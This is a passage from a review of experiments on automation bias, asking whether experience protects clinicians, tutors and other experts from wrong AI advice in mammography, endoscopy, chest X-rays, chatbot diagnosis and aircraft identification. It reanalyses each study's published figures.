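Time pressure increased reliance on the AI, whereas experience reduced it. For half of the images, participants had only ten seconds per image, with a countdown on the screen. Their average reliance score was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. In the regression, the weight on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48.

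The pathologists' greater reliance on the AI under the countdown may have been reasonable, because their own estimates were less accurate then. If the AI was as accurate as an unhurried pathologist, the best weight to give its advice would rise from 0.50 to about 0.56, an increase close to the change in the reliance score.

There were 19 negative consultations in 280 assessments with the countdown, and 19 in 280 without it. The errors averaged 27.8 points from the truth with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but 19 cases per condition are too few for a firm conclusion. A ten-second countdown also differs from the time pressure in a hospital, where pathologists have to hurry because of the number of cases waiting but can usually spend longer on a difficult one.

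### When the AI misses a cancer

An AI system can also mislead by failing to mark something. In an experiment by Taib, Partridge and colleagues (*Automation bias in action*, 2026), readers' sensitivity fell from 71 to 39 percent on mammograms where an AI system missed the cancer, according to medical news sites in July 2026.

Ten readers from the breast screening program of Britain's National Health Service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The system had missed the cancer in 14 of the mammograms. The median reader found ten of these 14 cancers without the AI but only five or six with it. The difficulty of the images alone doesn't explain why readers missed cancers with the AI that they had found without it.

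Cameras recorded the readers' fixations, the moments when their eyes rested on one spot. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers' interpretation that readers searched less when the AI had not highlighted the right area.

The fixation rate changed much less than detection did, with about 13 fixations instead of 14 over a 30-second reading. This is consistent with a slightly less thorough search, but the fixation rate alone can't show whether a reader never looked at the tumor or looked at it and decided it was harmless.

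The researchers also reported that gaze changed only when the AI was wrong. But the experiment had little chance of detecting a change when the AI correctly left a healthy breast unmarked, because only six of the 60 mammograms were such cases. A reader who sees no mark doesn't know whether the AI has missed a cancer or the breast is healthy, so if the absence of a mark made readers relax, it should have done so in both situations.

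These readers made fewer false positives with the AI even on the 14 healthy cases that it wrongly marked, where specificity rose from 21 percent without AI to 39 percent with it. Marks with low scores may have reassured readers, since the system displayed any area scoring at least 10 on a suspicion scale from 0 to 100. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy case with two marks scored 35 and one scored 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on it without the AI, but only two did with it.

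Alternatively, readers may have become less willing overall to call women back in the second round, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity whether or not the AI was right about a particular case. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* reports the same combination in a different test, where AI support lowered sensitivity by 7 percent and raised specificity by 28 percent. All of Taib's readers worked without AI first, so the order of the rounds may also have contributed.

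Older research makes it more believable that missing marks have a real effect. *The message matters* reviews experiments with computer-aided detection, in which software highlights possible cancers. People missed fewer cancers when the software highlighted them, but when it didn't, they missed more than people without the software. The benefit from correct marks can outweigh this harm. RSNA (2025) describes another eye-tracking experiment, in which AI support improved radiologists' detection of breast cancer and helped them focus more on suspicious areas.

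These results suggest that experience protects better against false alarms than against misses. A radiologist who sees a false alarm can inspect the marked spot and recognize a normal vessel. When the AI misses something, there is no mark to inspect, and she has to keep searching as if the system weren't there. But the evidence comes from different tasks, and Taib and colleagues' abstract doesn't break the results down by experience, so we can't tell from it whether beginners would have missed more cancers or fewer.

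### Radiologists and other physicians reading chest X-rays

Gaube and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, compared radiologists with internal medicine and emergency physicians, who read chest X-rays less often. This is the X-ray experiment that The Medical Republic described. All of the advice participants received came from human experts, but the researchers labeled some of it as AI output. Some of the advice was wrong.

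The radiologists, unlike the other physicians, rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI. Yet wrong advice reduced diagnostic accuracy whichever label it carried, and *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the harm as similar. The radiologists' lower opinion of AI advice evidently wasn't enough to keep its errors out of their diagnoses. A survey of specialists' trust in AI might therefore make them seem more independent of it than they are.

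In a larger experiment, *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu and colleagues (2024) studied 140 radiologists on 15 chest X-ray diagnostic tasks. Years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict how much the assistance helped or harmed a radiologist. Those who performed worse alone did not consistently benefit more. The AI's errors mattered a good deal, since inaccurate predictions made the radiologists' performance worse.

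Yu and colleagues' result conflicts less with the Cologne and aneurysm results than it may seem to, because it concerns the overall effect of assistance, whereas the Cologne experiment isolated the effect of wrong advice. If experience halved both the harm a radiologist suffers from wrong predictions and the gain she gets from right ones, her average benefit from the AI could be about the same as a novice's, even though she responds to it quite differently.

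With 140 participants, Yu and colleagues could observe far more of the variation between individual radiologists than an experiment with three or five senior readers could. Their results are a reason not to use years of experience to decide who can safely work with AI, since two radiologists with the same credentials may respond differently to the same system.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) compared radiologists' assessments with those of an ideal decision-maker who combines all the available information correctly. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight relative to their own readings. They also failed to account for the overlap between their readings and the AI's predictions, which were based on the same X-ray.

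These mistakes need different remedies. A radiologist who underweights the AI's prediction should move further toward it when it reflects information she lacks. One who ignores the overlap between the AI's information and her own may become too sure of a diagnosis when the AI's prediction matches it. Encouraging radiologists to trust the AI more could correct the underweighting but worsen the overconfidence.

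Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless these mistakes can be corrected, it is usually better to give a case to either the AI or a radiologist alone than to a radiologist with AI assistance. The two papers share several authors, so they aren't independent evidence. The AI systems also date from before 2025, but a more recent experiment in another specialty found the same tendency to reject correct advice.

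### Rejected advice in Barrett's esophagus

Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, studied 22 endoscopists who looked for early cancer in videos of Barrett's esophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can become cancerous. Four counted as experts because of their experience with the condition and its treatment. The endoscopists judged each video with and without AI, and the researchers recorded how each decision changed.

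The published counts make it possible to compare experts and non-experts on both right and wrong advice.

| | Non-experts (18) | Experts (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without AI | 509 of 752 (68%) | 201 of 282 (71%) |
| Correct with AI | 562 of 752 (75%) | 208 of 282 (74%) |
| Changed a wrong answer when the AI was right | 70 of 183 (38%) | 16 of 57 (28%) |
| Changed a right answer when the AI was wrong | 15 of 52 (29%) | 5 of 18 (28%) |

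When the AI was wrong, the experts abandoned correct answers about as often as the non-experts did, and they corrected fewer of their own wrong answers when it was right. They showed no sign of being better at telling good AI advice from bad. The non-experts were slightly less accurate than the experts before seeing the AI's advice and equally accurate afterward. With only four experts and 18 cases in the smallest category, the experts' rates are very uncertain, but they do not support the idea that expertise protects against anchoring.

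The AI was right in 85 percent of these decisions, so always accepting its answer would have been more accurate than either group was. The endoscopists ended with a wrong diagnosis despite correct AI advice in 165 of 1,034 decisions (16 percent). They changed a right diagnosis to a wrong one after wrong advice in only 20 (about 2 percent).

Roser and colleagues suggest that algorithm aversion may explain it. Their experiment had no human adviser for comparison, so it can't distinguish a dislike of machines from a general reluctance to change one's mind. In interviews, the endoscopists often couldn't give a specific reason for disregarding the AI and said that it "did not feel right". The experts were also more confident than the non-experts regardless of how well they performed, which fits the idea that confidence can make people resist good advice as well as bad.

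Participants changed 31 of 710 initially correct diagnoses to incorrect ones, about 4 percent. The paper's abstract reports this figure as 9 percent, but in the detailed results, 9 percent is the share of all decision changes that went from right to wrong despite correct AI advice (11 of 122).

The experts may not have been much more skilled at this task than the non-experts. They averaged 15 years of clinical practice, compared with ten for the non-experts, and saw 71 patients with the condition each year, compared with about 60. Their unaided accuracy was only about four points higher. The result may therefore reflect who was labeled an "expert" more than the effect of a large difference in ability.

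### From reader experiments to clinical practice

Planting errors reduces the number of cases each reader has to work through. If a system were wrong in one case out of 50, a reader would need about 600 cases to encounter as many errors as the Cologne readers did in 40. Planting errors also lets researchers show the same image with correct advice to some people and wrong advice to others. An experiment with this kind of control or an unaided baseline can show that the advice itself caused mistakes.

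The number of patients harmed also depends on how often the AI errs. Suppose seven of every 1,000 women screened have cancer, and the AI fails to mark one in ten of those cancers. If readers' sensitivity to unmarked cancers falls by 32 percentage points, as it did in Taib and colleagues' experiment, they will miss about one additional cancer for every 4,500 women screened.

That loss has to be weighed against the cancers that readers find because of the AI. MASAI, a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, compared AI-supported reading of mammograms with the usual reading by two radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, while the reading workload fell by 44 percent. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76). These results already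 reflect any cancers that readers missed because the AI had not marked them.

Errors are common in some clinical tasks, however. About 2 percent of people have a cerebral aneurysm. If a system detected 90 percent of aneurysms and correctly cleared 90 percent of people without one, then out of every 1,000 people it would flag 18 with an aneurysm and 98 without one. With false alarms that common, how inexperienced readers responded to them in Kim and colleagues' experiment could matter every day.

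The frequency of disease and of AI errors can also change how readers behave. In the study of reader bias, radiologists working without AI on a set with many cancers had markedly higher sensitivity and lower specificity than the radiologists who had originally screened the same women. Readers look at images differently when they expect to find cancer, so an experiment with many cancers may give a poor estimate of how they respond to AI in routine screening.

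The conditions of these experiments could bias the results in either direction. Readers may be less careful because no patient depends on their answer. But they also see frequent AI errors, from which they can learn that the system is unreliable. In practice, a long run of good performance may leave even a senior radiologist unprepared for a failure. Hall quotes a commentary by the radiologist Paola Clauser, who worries that experienced readers accustomed to a good system could overlook a decline in its performance after a software update.

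A trial like MASAI avoids these problems because its patients and its AI errors are real. But it measures the combined performance of the radiologists and the AI, so we can't tell from a good overall result whether senior radiologists caught more of the AI's mistakes than junior ones did.

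## Randomized trials with physicians using predictions and chatbots

Most physicians diagnose from a patient's history, an examination and test results as well as images. They increasingly ask chatbots for help, and a chatbot usually gives reasons for its diagnosis. Those reasons could make a wrong answer more convincing or give an expert something to check.

### The Lahore trial

In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences led a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. According to the preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, all of them had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, which covered what large language models (the systems behind chatbots) can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could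 use their usual reference sources and, if they wanted, a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o, a 2024 version of OpenAI's chatbot.

Half of the physicians received ChatGPT's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registration, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and says trained doctors should be able to identify them.

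Three physicians graded the answers. Under the protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, they did not know who had written an answer or which group that person was in. In the scoring MedPath describes, participants named three leading diagnoses and earned one point for each plausible diagnosis and one for each correct finding for or against it. They could also earn up to one point for each of three proposed next steps. Their final choice of most likely diagnosis earned 18 points if it was the most accurate answer, 9 if it was reasonable and 0 if it was wrong.

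| | Unchanged advice (22 physicians) | Errors in three of six (22 physicians) | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Final diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The two rows overlap considerably because the final diagnosis counts heavily toward the total score. The physicians who received flawed advice got nearly one more of the six final diagnoses wrong.

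These averages understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation, because three of the flawed group's six recommendations were unchanged. If the two groups did equally well on those three cases, the flawed group's unadjusted score for the final diagnosis was about 29 points lower on the other three. The averages also include physicians who never looked at the advice, as NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 percent of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If they did so on every case and the others were unaffected, wrong advice lowered the scores of those who read it by about 41 points.

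On the same assumptions, physicians chose the right diagnosis in about 62 percent of cases when the advice contained planted errors and about 90 percent when it was correct. Like the Cologne mammography experiment, this trial had no unaided group, so we can't tell how much of the gap arose because wrong advice misled physicians and how much because they lacked correct advice.

Twenty hours of AI training clearly didn't make physicians immune. But everyone had the training, so the trial can't show how many more errors untrained physicians would have accepted. (A follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, randomized 72 AI-trained physicians to test a nudge.)

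The trial provides even less evidence about medical experience. Participants needed a medical degree and full or provisional registration, so recent graduates could take part alongside senior doctors, and the abstract doesn't break down the results by experience. A breakdown would not have been very informative, because the margin of error on the total score was already 5.7 points. If researchers split the participants into equal halves by experience, the margin on the difference between the halves would be about twice that, or 11 points. If seniors lost eight points fewer than juniors, a trial of this size would usually not detect the difference.

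### Biased predictions, with and without explanations

An earlier and much larger experiment included a baseline without AI, which the Lahore trial lacked. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states between April 2022 and January 2023. Participants read about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They judged two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard AI model and three with predictions from a systematically biased one.

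Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, give an example of a biased model that rated pneumonia as highly likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. About half of the participants saw only the predictions. The others also saw a heatmap, which colors the areas of the chest X-ray that the model relied on. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 percent of the time.

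| Change in accuracy from 73.0% | Prediction only | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 points (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 points (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Without heatmaps, the biased predictions did about four times as much harm as the standard ones did good. If both effects held in practice, the AI would do more harm than good overall once more than about one in five predictions was biased. The model based its diagnosis on the X-ray, whereas the clinicians also had the patient's symptoms, examination and laboratory results, which they could have used to correct it.

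The heatmaps should in principle have exposed the bias, because for patients over 80 they highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. But a clinician would have had to notice that the highlighted area was bone, realize that bone density has nothing to do with pneumonia, and then discount the prediction. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. This is difficult with a heatmap because it shows which areas of an image influenced the prediction but not how. Ribs lie over the lungs on a chest X-ray, so someone who already suspects pneumonia might mistake a highlighted rib for a patch of lung.

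The participants were general hospital clinicians with a median age of 34, and a radiologist might have been less easily confused. The published abstract doesn't report results separately for physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, or for senior and junior staff.

Jabbour and colleagues concluded that explanations did not mitigate the harm, which is a little stronger than their figures support. With the biased model, clinicians who saw heatmaps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who didn't, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The heatmaps may therefore have slightly reduced accuracy or removed more than half of the harm.

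### Older estimates and newer reviews

In reviews of older decision support, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) put negative consultations at 6 to 11 percent, and Lyell and Coiera (2017) reported a 26 percent higher risk of a wrong decision when the decision support is wrong. The 26 percent is relative, so an error rate of 20 percent would rise to about 25 percent. In Jabbour's experiment, biased predictions raised the share of wrong diagnoses from 27.0 to 38.3 percent, a relative increase of 42 percent.

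Negative consultations appear less common, but if 6 to 11 percent refers to all consultations and the advice was wrong in a quarter of them, clinicians gave up a correct judgment in 24 to 44 percent of those with wrong advice.

The software of that period included prescribing alerts and programs that read electrocardiograms (ECGs), the traces of the heart's electrical activity. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on chatbots in infectious disease medicine, recounts a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's incorrect diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10 percent, the error led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. These systems were much cruder than current ones, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often physicians follow AI errors now, but they show that the problem existed long before chatbots wrote fluent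 explanations.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a newer review, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI support reduced accuracy to below the unaided level. The review reports that correct support made an accurate decision ten times as probable, which must refer to odds unless participants were right less than a tenth of the time without it. It also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often, and that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify.

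The last two findings may be connected. A cardiologist can compare a suggested diagnosis with what she remembers of similar patients, while a junior doctor has to look it up. If expertise protects people by making suggestions easier to check, it should protect them less under time pressure or on rare diseases, where even a specialist has little to compare the suggestion with.

### Agreement, influence and rejected advice

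Campagner and colleagues analyzed four medical studies in which clinicians recorded an answer before seeing the AI's. This let the researchers distinguish clinicians who changed their answer to match the AI's from those who already agreed with it. They count 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions, although the groups they describe add up to 314 people. The endoscopy study supplied 274 of the clinicians and about 12,000 of the decisions, so it largely determines any overall average.

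| Study | Clinicians | Final answer matched the AI | Changed answer to match the AI | Misled by wrong advice, relative to holding firm | Kept an error despite right advice, relative to correcting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy videos | 274 | 81% | 7% | 0.21 | 1.90 |
| Spine X-rays | 7 | 72% | 19% | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| ECGs | 21 | 79% | 10% | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| Knee MRI scans | 12 | 71% | 3% | 0.02 | 6.94 |

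In the endoscopy study, clinicians' final answers matched the AI's 81 percent of the time, but they had changed their answer to match it in only 7 percent of cases. In most of the others, they had agreed with the AI from the start, so the 81 percent greatly overstates how often they deferred to it.

The last two columns are odds ratios. A value below 1 in the first means that clinicians who were right usually kept their answer when the AI contradicted them. A value above 1 in the second means that clinicians who were wrong usually kept their answer even though the AI was right. Across all four studies, the values were 0.19 and 2.00, so clinicians kept about five correct answers for each one they gave up, and about two wrong answers for each one they corrected.

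Campagner and colleagues treat only values well above 1 as evidence of automation bias, and by that standard none of the four studies shows it overall. But the standard is lenient. The 0.30 in the ECG study means that clinicians gave up about a quarter of their correct answers when the AI contradicted them, which would be alarming if a system made many errors. The 0.02 for MRI scans is hard to accept because the values for the separate groups of radiologists, though still low, range from 0.06 to 0.22.

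Expertise seems to have mostly made physicians more resistant to both correct and incorrect advice. In the MRI study, sub-specialists who saw the AI's diagnosis without an explanation changed their answer to match it in 3 percent of cases, compared with 6 percent for other specialists. They were misled slightly less often (a ratio of 0.06 against 0.10) but held on to their own errors more (6.40 against 3.54). The study had only 12 radiologists, so these differences could be due to chance. If they are real, the sub-specialists resemble the stubborn specialist in the earlier example. Neither group became measurably more accurate with the AI's help.

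The ECG study fits the same pattern. Novices who saw the AI's diagnosis without an explanation changed their answer in about one case in four, always to agree with the AI, while experts did so in fewer than one in ten. The AI was right on 70 percent of the traces and participants overall were right on 56 percent, so the novices were often right to switch. Experts rejected most of the advice that would have corrected their mistakes.

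The X-ray study suggests the opposite. When they agreed with the AI, specialists were wrong in about one in ten cases, compared with about one in twenty for residents and sub-specialists. But only seven orthopedists took part in total, so one unusual participant could account for the difference.

Resistance to correct advice may also explain an early result with chatbots. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave physicians in family, internal and emergency medicine access to GPT-4. The model performed well alone, but the physicians' diagnostic reasoning was not significantly better with it than with conventional resources. Campagner's data may overstate this resistance somewhat, because the clinicians in that study had already committed to an answer.

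### Is written reasoning harder to resist?

A predictive model gives a physician only a conclusion, such as a score of 85 percent for pneumonia, while a chatbot also gives reasons. If the chatbot lists the fever, the cough and the shadow on the X-ray, the physician recalls those findings more easily when she makes her own judgment, much as a high sentencing demand made incriminating facts easier to recall. She may then treat the list as new evidence, even though all of it was already in the patient's file.

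On the other hand, written reasoning gives an expert more to check than a bare score does. If the chatbot misstates a potassium level or attributes a symptom to the wrong disease, a specialist can see the mistake at once. Omissions are harder to catch. Suppose a patient has chest pain, sweating and an abnormal ECG, and the chatbot suggests a heart attack. Each finding it cites may be accurate, but it may have left out the difference in blood pressure between the two arms that suggests a torn aorta. Checking each sentence won't reveal that error, so the physician has to notice that the finding is missing.

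The Lahore trial can't show whether fluent language makes automation bias more likely, because both of its groups received written advice. A proper test would give some physicians a wrong diagnosis alone and others the same diagnosis with a fluent argument for it. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had directly tested the effect of fluency, but two experiments published in 2026 come closer to doing so.

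In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomized 101 US radiologists to work without AI or with GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The errors in the output came from GPT-4 itself. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, while the other two formats did not significantly improve accuracy.

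When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists gave the model's answer 30.4 percent of the time if it came with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6 percent if it was a single diagnosis. The longer reasoning evidently didn't make them more likely to accept a wrong answer. When the model listed five diagnoses, they gave the top one 80.0 percent of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five options look like a complete set, so physicians stop considering anything else.

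The model also made different errors in each format, which complicates the comparison. Its first choice was wrong on four of the 20 cases with step-by-step reasoning, five with a single diagnosis and seven with lists. Some of those errors may have been more tempting than others, and some radiologists would have made them without AI. When the researchers kept only the cases where the diagnosis and explanation were either right in every format or wrong in every format, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant. The overall benefits were similar for radiologists with less than 12 years' experience and those with more, but that comparison doesn't isolate how they responded to wrong advice.

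The second experiment, by Orson Xu and colleagues, used an AI tool for diagnosing skin conditions. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that fluent explanations of wrong diagnoses misled laypeople, while primary care physicians' accuracy held steady. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. Xu suggests that experts can judge an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced people may treat it as part of the evidence. But physicians also deferred more when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own, especially when it came with a written explanation.

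In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who saw a biased answer from a language model often failed to improve on their first diagnosis or did worse. Showing them the model's reasoning afterwards did not reduce the effect. The odds ratios were 45.9 before they saw the reasoning and 54.2 after, but the intervals are so wide (from about 6 to more than 5,800) that only the direction is informative. The physicians rated the biased answers lower than the others. They apparently sensed that something was wrong but couldn't find the right diagnosis, which is plausible because few of them would have seen these diseases.

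### Written cases and few senior specialists

Nearly all of this evidence comes from written cases, and *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* makes the same point about randomized trials of chatbots in general. Written cases can't capture how anchoring affects the information a physician gathers, because someone has already chosen the findings. In a consultation, the physician has to decide what to ask and which tests to order, and an early AI suggestion could narrow those choices. A physician who accepts a suggestion of heart failure, for example, may never ask about recent travel, and so never learn the fact that would have contradicted it.

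They also leave out some protections that real physicians have, such as seeing the patient again the next day, waiting for a blood test or asking a colleague. As in the image-reading experiments, errors in the Lahore trial were also more frequent than they usually are in practice.

Spitzer's radiologists averaged nearly 14 years in medicine, but few other trials of this kind had many experienced specialists, and those that recruit them often have too few for a useful comparison. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* tested 42 intermediate and senior orthopedic physicians and found no significant difference between the two levels in how much a language model helped them (p = 0.10). The researchers warn that this does not show the two groups benefited equally, and their sample included no junior physicians.

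## Experiments comparing experts and laypeople on the same task

Nearly everyone in the medical experiments had some professional training, so comparing them shows what further experience adds but not how much protection the training itself gives. To measure that protection, researchers have to give experts and laypeople the same task with the same AI advice, some of it wrong.

Few experiments have compared experts and laypeople on the same task, partly because suitable tasks are hard to find. Laypeople can't read a mammogram, for example, so they have no judgment of their own that bad advice could distort. But if laypeople can learn a task in a few minutes, experts may be no better at it. Experts are also hard to recruit. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) hoped to recruit 100 US national security professionals for an experiment, but stopped at 70 after several days without a new volunteer.

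### Tutors and online workers judging praise

In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), Chen, Li and colleagues compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants. Both groups read messages in which tutors praised a student for solving a math problem, and judged whether the praise was effective. Effective praise names what the student did well and credits effort instead of talent, so "good job" doesn't qualify. Two senior tutors and a learning scientist had decided the correct answers beforehand.

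Everyone first completed a short training module on praise, then judged 20 messages in each of five rounds. One round had no AI. In the other four, participants saw labels from GPT-4, a 2023 language model, which were right for 16 of the 20 messages. One of these four rounds showed only the labels, and the other three added written reasoning, highlighted passages or both.

| | Tutors, no AI | Tutors, AI label | Laypeople, no AI | Laypeople, AI label |
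|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors where the AI was wrong | 51.6% | 66.0% | 53.6% | 75.5% |
| Errors where the AI was right | 25.1% | 20.6% | 22.3% | 13.4% |
| Overall accuracy | 69.6% | 70.3% | 71.4% | 74.2% |

Wrong labels from the AI raised the tutors' error rate by 14.4 percentage points and the laypeople's by 21.9. Both groups got about half of these messages wrong even without the AI.

The tutors also made less use of right labels, which reduced their errors by 4.5 points, compared with 8.9 for the laypeople. Because four labels in five were right, the tutors lost more accuracy by underusing right labels than they gained by resisting wrong ones. The labels raised the laypeople's overall accuracy by 2.8 points and the tutors' by only 0.7. Across all five rounds, the laypeople were right 74.7 percent of the time and the tutors 71.2 percent. Either group would have been right 80 percent of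 the time by accepting every label.

The tutors would have been more accurate than the laypeople, reversing the ranking, if the AI had labeled fewer than about 57 percent of the messages correctly and both groups had followed its right and wrong labels at the same rates as before.

Wrong AI labels raised experts' errors by 14.4 points and laypeople's by 21.9. That 7.5-point difference could be due to chance, because each participant saw only four wrong labels per round and the published spreads imply a margin of error of roughly ten points or more. But laypeople's errors rose more in all four rounds with AI, which makes a real difference more likely.

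The tutors made errors on 75.0 percent of the wrongly labeled messages when GPT-4 gave written reasoning for its label, compared with 66.0 percent when they saw only the label. On correctly labeled messages, their error rate was 15.6 percent with the reasoning and 20.6 percent without it. The reasoning apparently made them more willing to accept the label whether or not it was right.

The main weakness of the experiment is that the tutors were no better at the task than the laypeople when both worked without AI, perhaps because the training module taught the laypeople what the tutors already knew. More accurate people have good reason to give advice less weight, as explained earlier, but that reason didn't apply to these tutors. The tutors were also younger, averaging 22 years old to the laypeople's 39. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the effect of being a trained tutor, and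 perhaps of thinking of oneself as one, than of the effect of superior skill.

### Resistance to good and bad advice

Logg's team found a similar reluctance among the national security professionals. They compared the 70 professionals with 301 laypeople from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for online work. Participants estimated a man's weight from a photograph and the probability of three events: that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, that a North American or European government would impose sanctions over a cyberattack by the end of that year, and that Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by July 2017. They then saw advice and could revise their answers. Everyone received the same advice, but some were told it came from an algorithm and others were told it came from a person.

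Among the 282 laypeople and 61 professionals who completed all four tasks, the professionals gave the advice much less weight, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. They moved toward the advice by less than the 30 percent typical in such research. The laypeople gave more weight to the algorithm than to the person, while the professionals heavily discounted both.

Logg and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete confidence in the wrong outcome. Always answering 50 percent scores 0.5. When the advice supposedly came from a person, the professionals and laypeople were about equally accurate. When it supposedly came from an algorithm, the laypeople were more accurate, and the researchers concluded that ignoring the algorithm had made the professionals less accurate.

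That conclusion depends on how three events turned out. The advice scored 0.08 on Tesla, 0.42 on Britain and 1.55 on sanctions, which it had given a probability of only 12 percent. The United States imposed sanctions on December 29, two days before the deadline. If it had waited until January, the same advice would have scored 0.03. Tesla missed the target by only 3,770 cars, and the advice would have scored 1.28 if Tesla had reached it. Three forecasts, two of them on events with such close outcomes, are too few to show that the professionals' caution was generally a mistake.

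It is also unclear how much forecasting skill the professionals had. They averaged 3.7 on a scale of how often they made forecasts at work, from 1 (barely ever) to 7 (several times a day), while the laypeople averaged 2.3. The photograph and the Tesla question were outside the professionals' field. The professionals were older than the laypeople, and all but three were men, so something other than expertise may explain why they took less advice.

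Whether experts are better at telling right advice from wrong depends on how often they correct a wrong answer after right advice and how often they give up a right answer after wrong advice. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) calculated both rates from two earlier experiments with the same design. In one, 244 people without special expertise made judgments about art. In the other, 223 professionals averaging 15.5 years of dermatology experience judged skin cases. Each participant judged 24 cases, and the AI was wrong on five of them.

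Before seeing the wrong advice, both groups were right on about 51 percent of those five cases. Afterwards, accuracy fell by 17.2 points in the art experiment and 7.1 points in the dermatology experiment. Liu warns that this difference is only descriptive, because the studies used different tasks and different participants. People may find it easier to change their minds about a painting than about a skin lesion.

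We can calculate similar rates for Chen's experiment by comparing the round without AI with the round that showed only the label. These rates are net changes, because the experiment didn't record an answer before showing each label.

| | Wrong answers corrected after right advice | Right answers given up after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Praise: laypeople | 40% | 47% |
| Praise: tutors | 18% | 30% |
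| Art: laypeople | 31% | 33% |
| Skin cases: professionals | 10% | 15% |

In both comparisons, the experts gave up fewer right answers than the laypeople but also corrected fewer wrong ones, and the difference in corrections was proportionally larger. The tutors, for example, gave up right answers about two-thirds as often as the laypeople but corrected wrong ones less than half as often, a pattern similar to that of the stubborn specialist in the earlier example.

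The art experiment shows the same trade-off across individuals. Participants who were more accurate after wrong advice tended to be less accurate on the 19 cases where the AI was right (correlation of −0.42). The relationship was weaker in dermatology. An organization that chooses reviewers by how well they resist planted errors might therefore select people who ignore the AI, unless it also tests them with correct advice.

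Merely thinking of oneself as an expert may produce some of this resistance. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports a personal finance experiment in which participants who rated their own expertise highly accepted less advice as the experiment went on, even though all of the advice was sound. The decline was smaller when the AI withheld its advice on some decisions. The researchers attribute the decline to the effort of repeatedly reconciling the AI's recommendations with one's own opinion. If they are right, experts may reject advice partly because they are tired of evaluating it.

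### Cadets and the public identifying aircraft

The result was more encouraging in a study whose two groups differed greatly in skill. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and 702 university-educated members of the public of about the same age from nine countries. Participants had to identify an aircraft as friendly or enemy by checking the shape of its wings and tail against a guide. In practice rounds without time pressure, the cadets were right 77 percent of the time and the public 52 percent, barely better than guessing.

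Participants then classified ten aircraft with a time limit of seven or ten seconds. After most answers, they saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendations were right or wrong at random. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of trials and members of the public in 9.0 percent.

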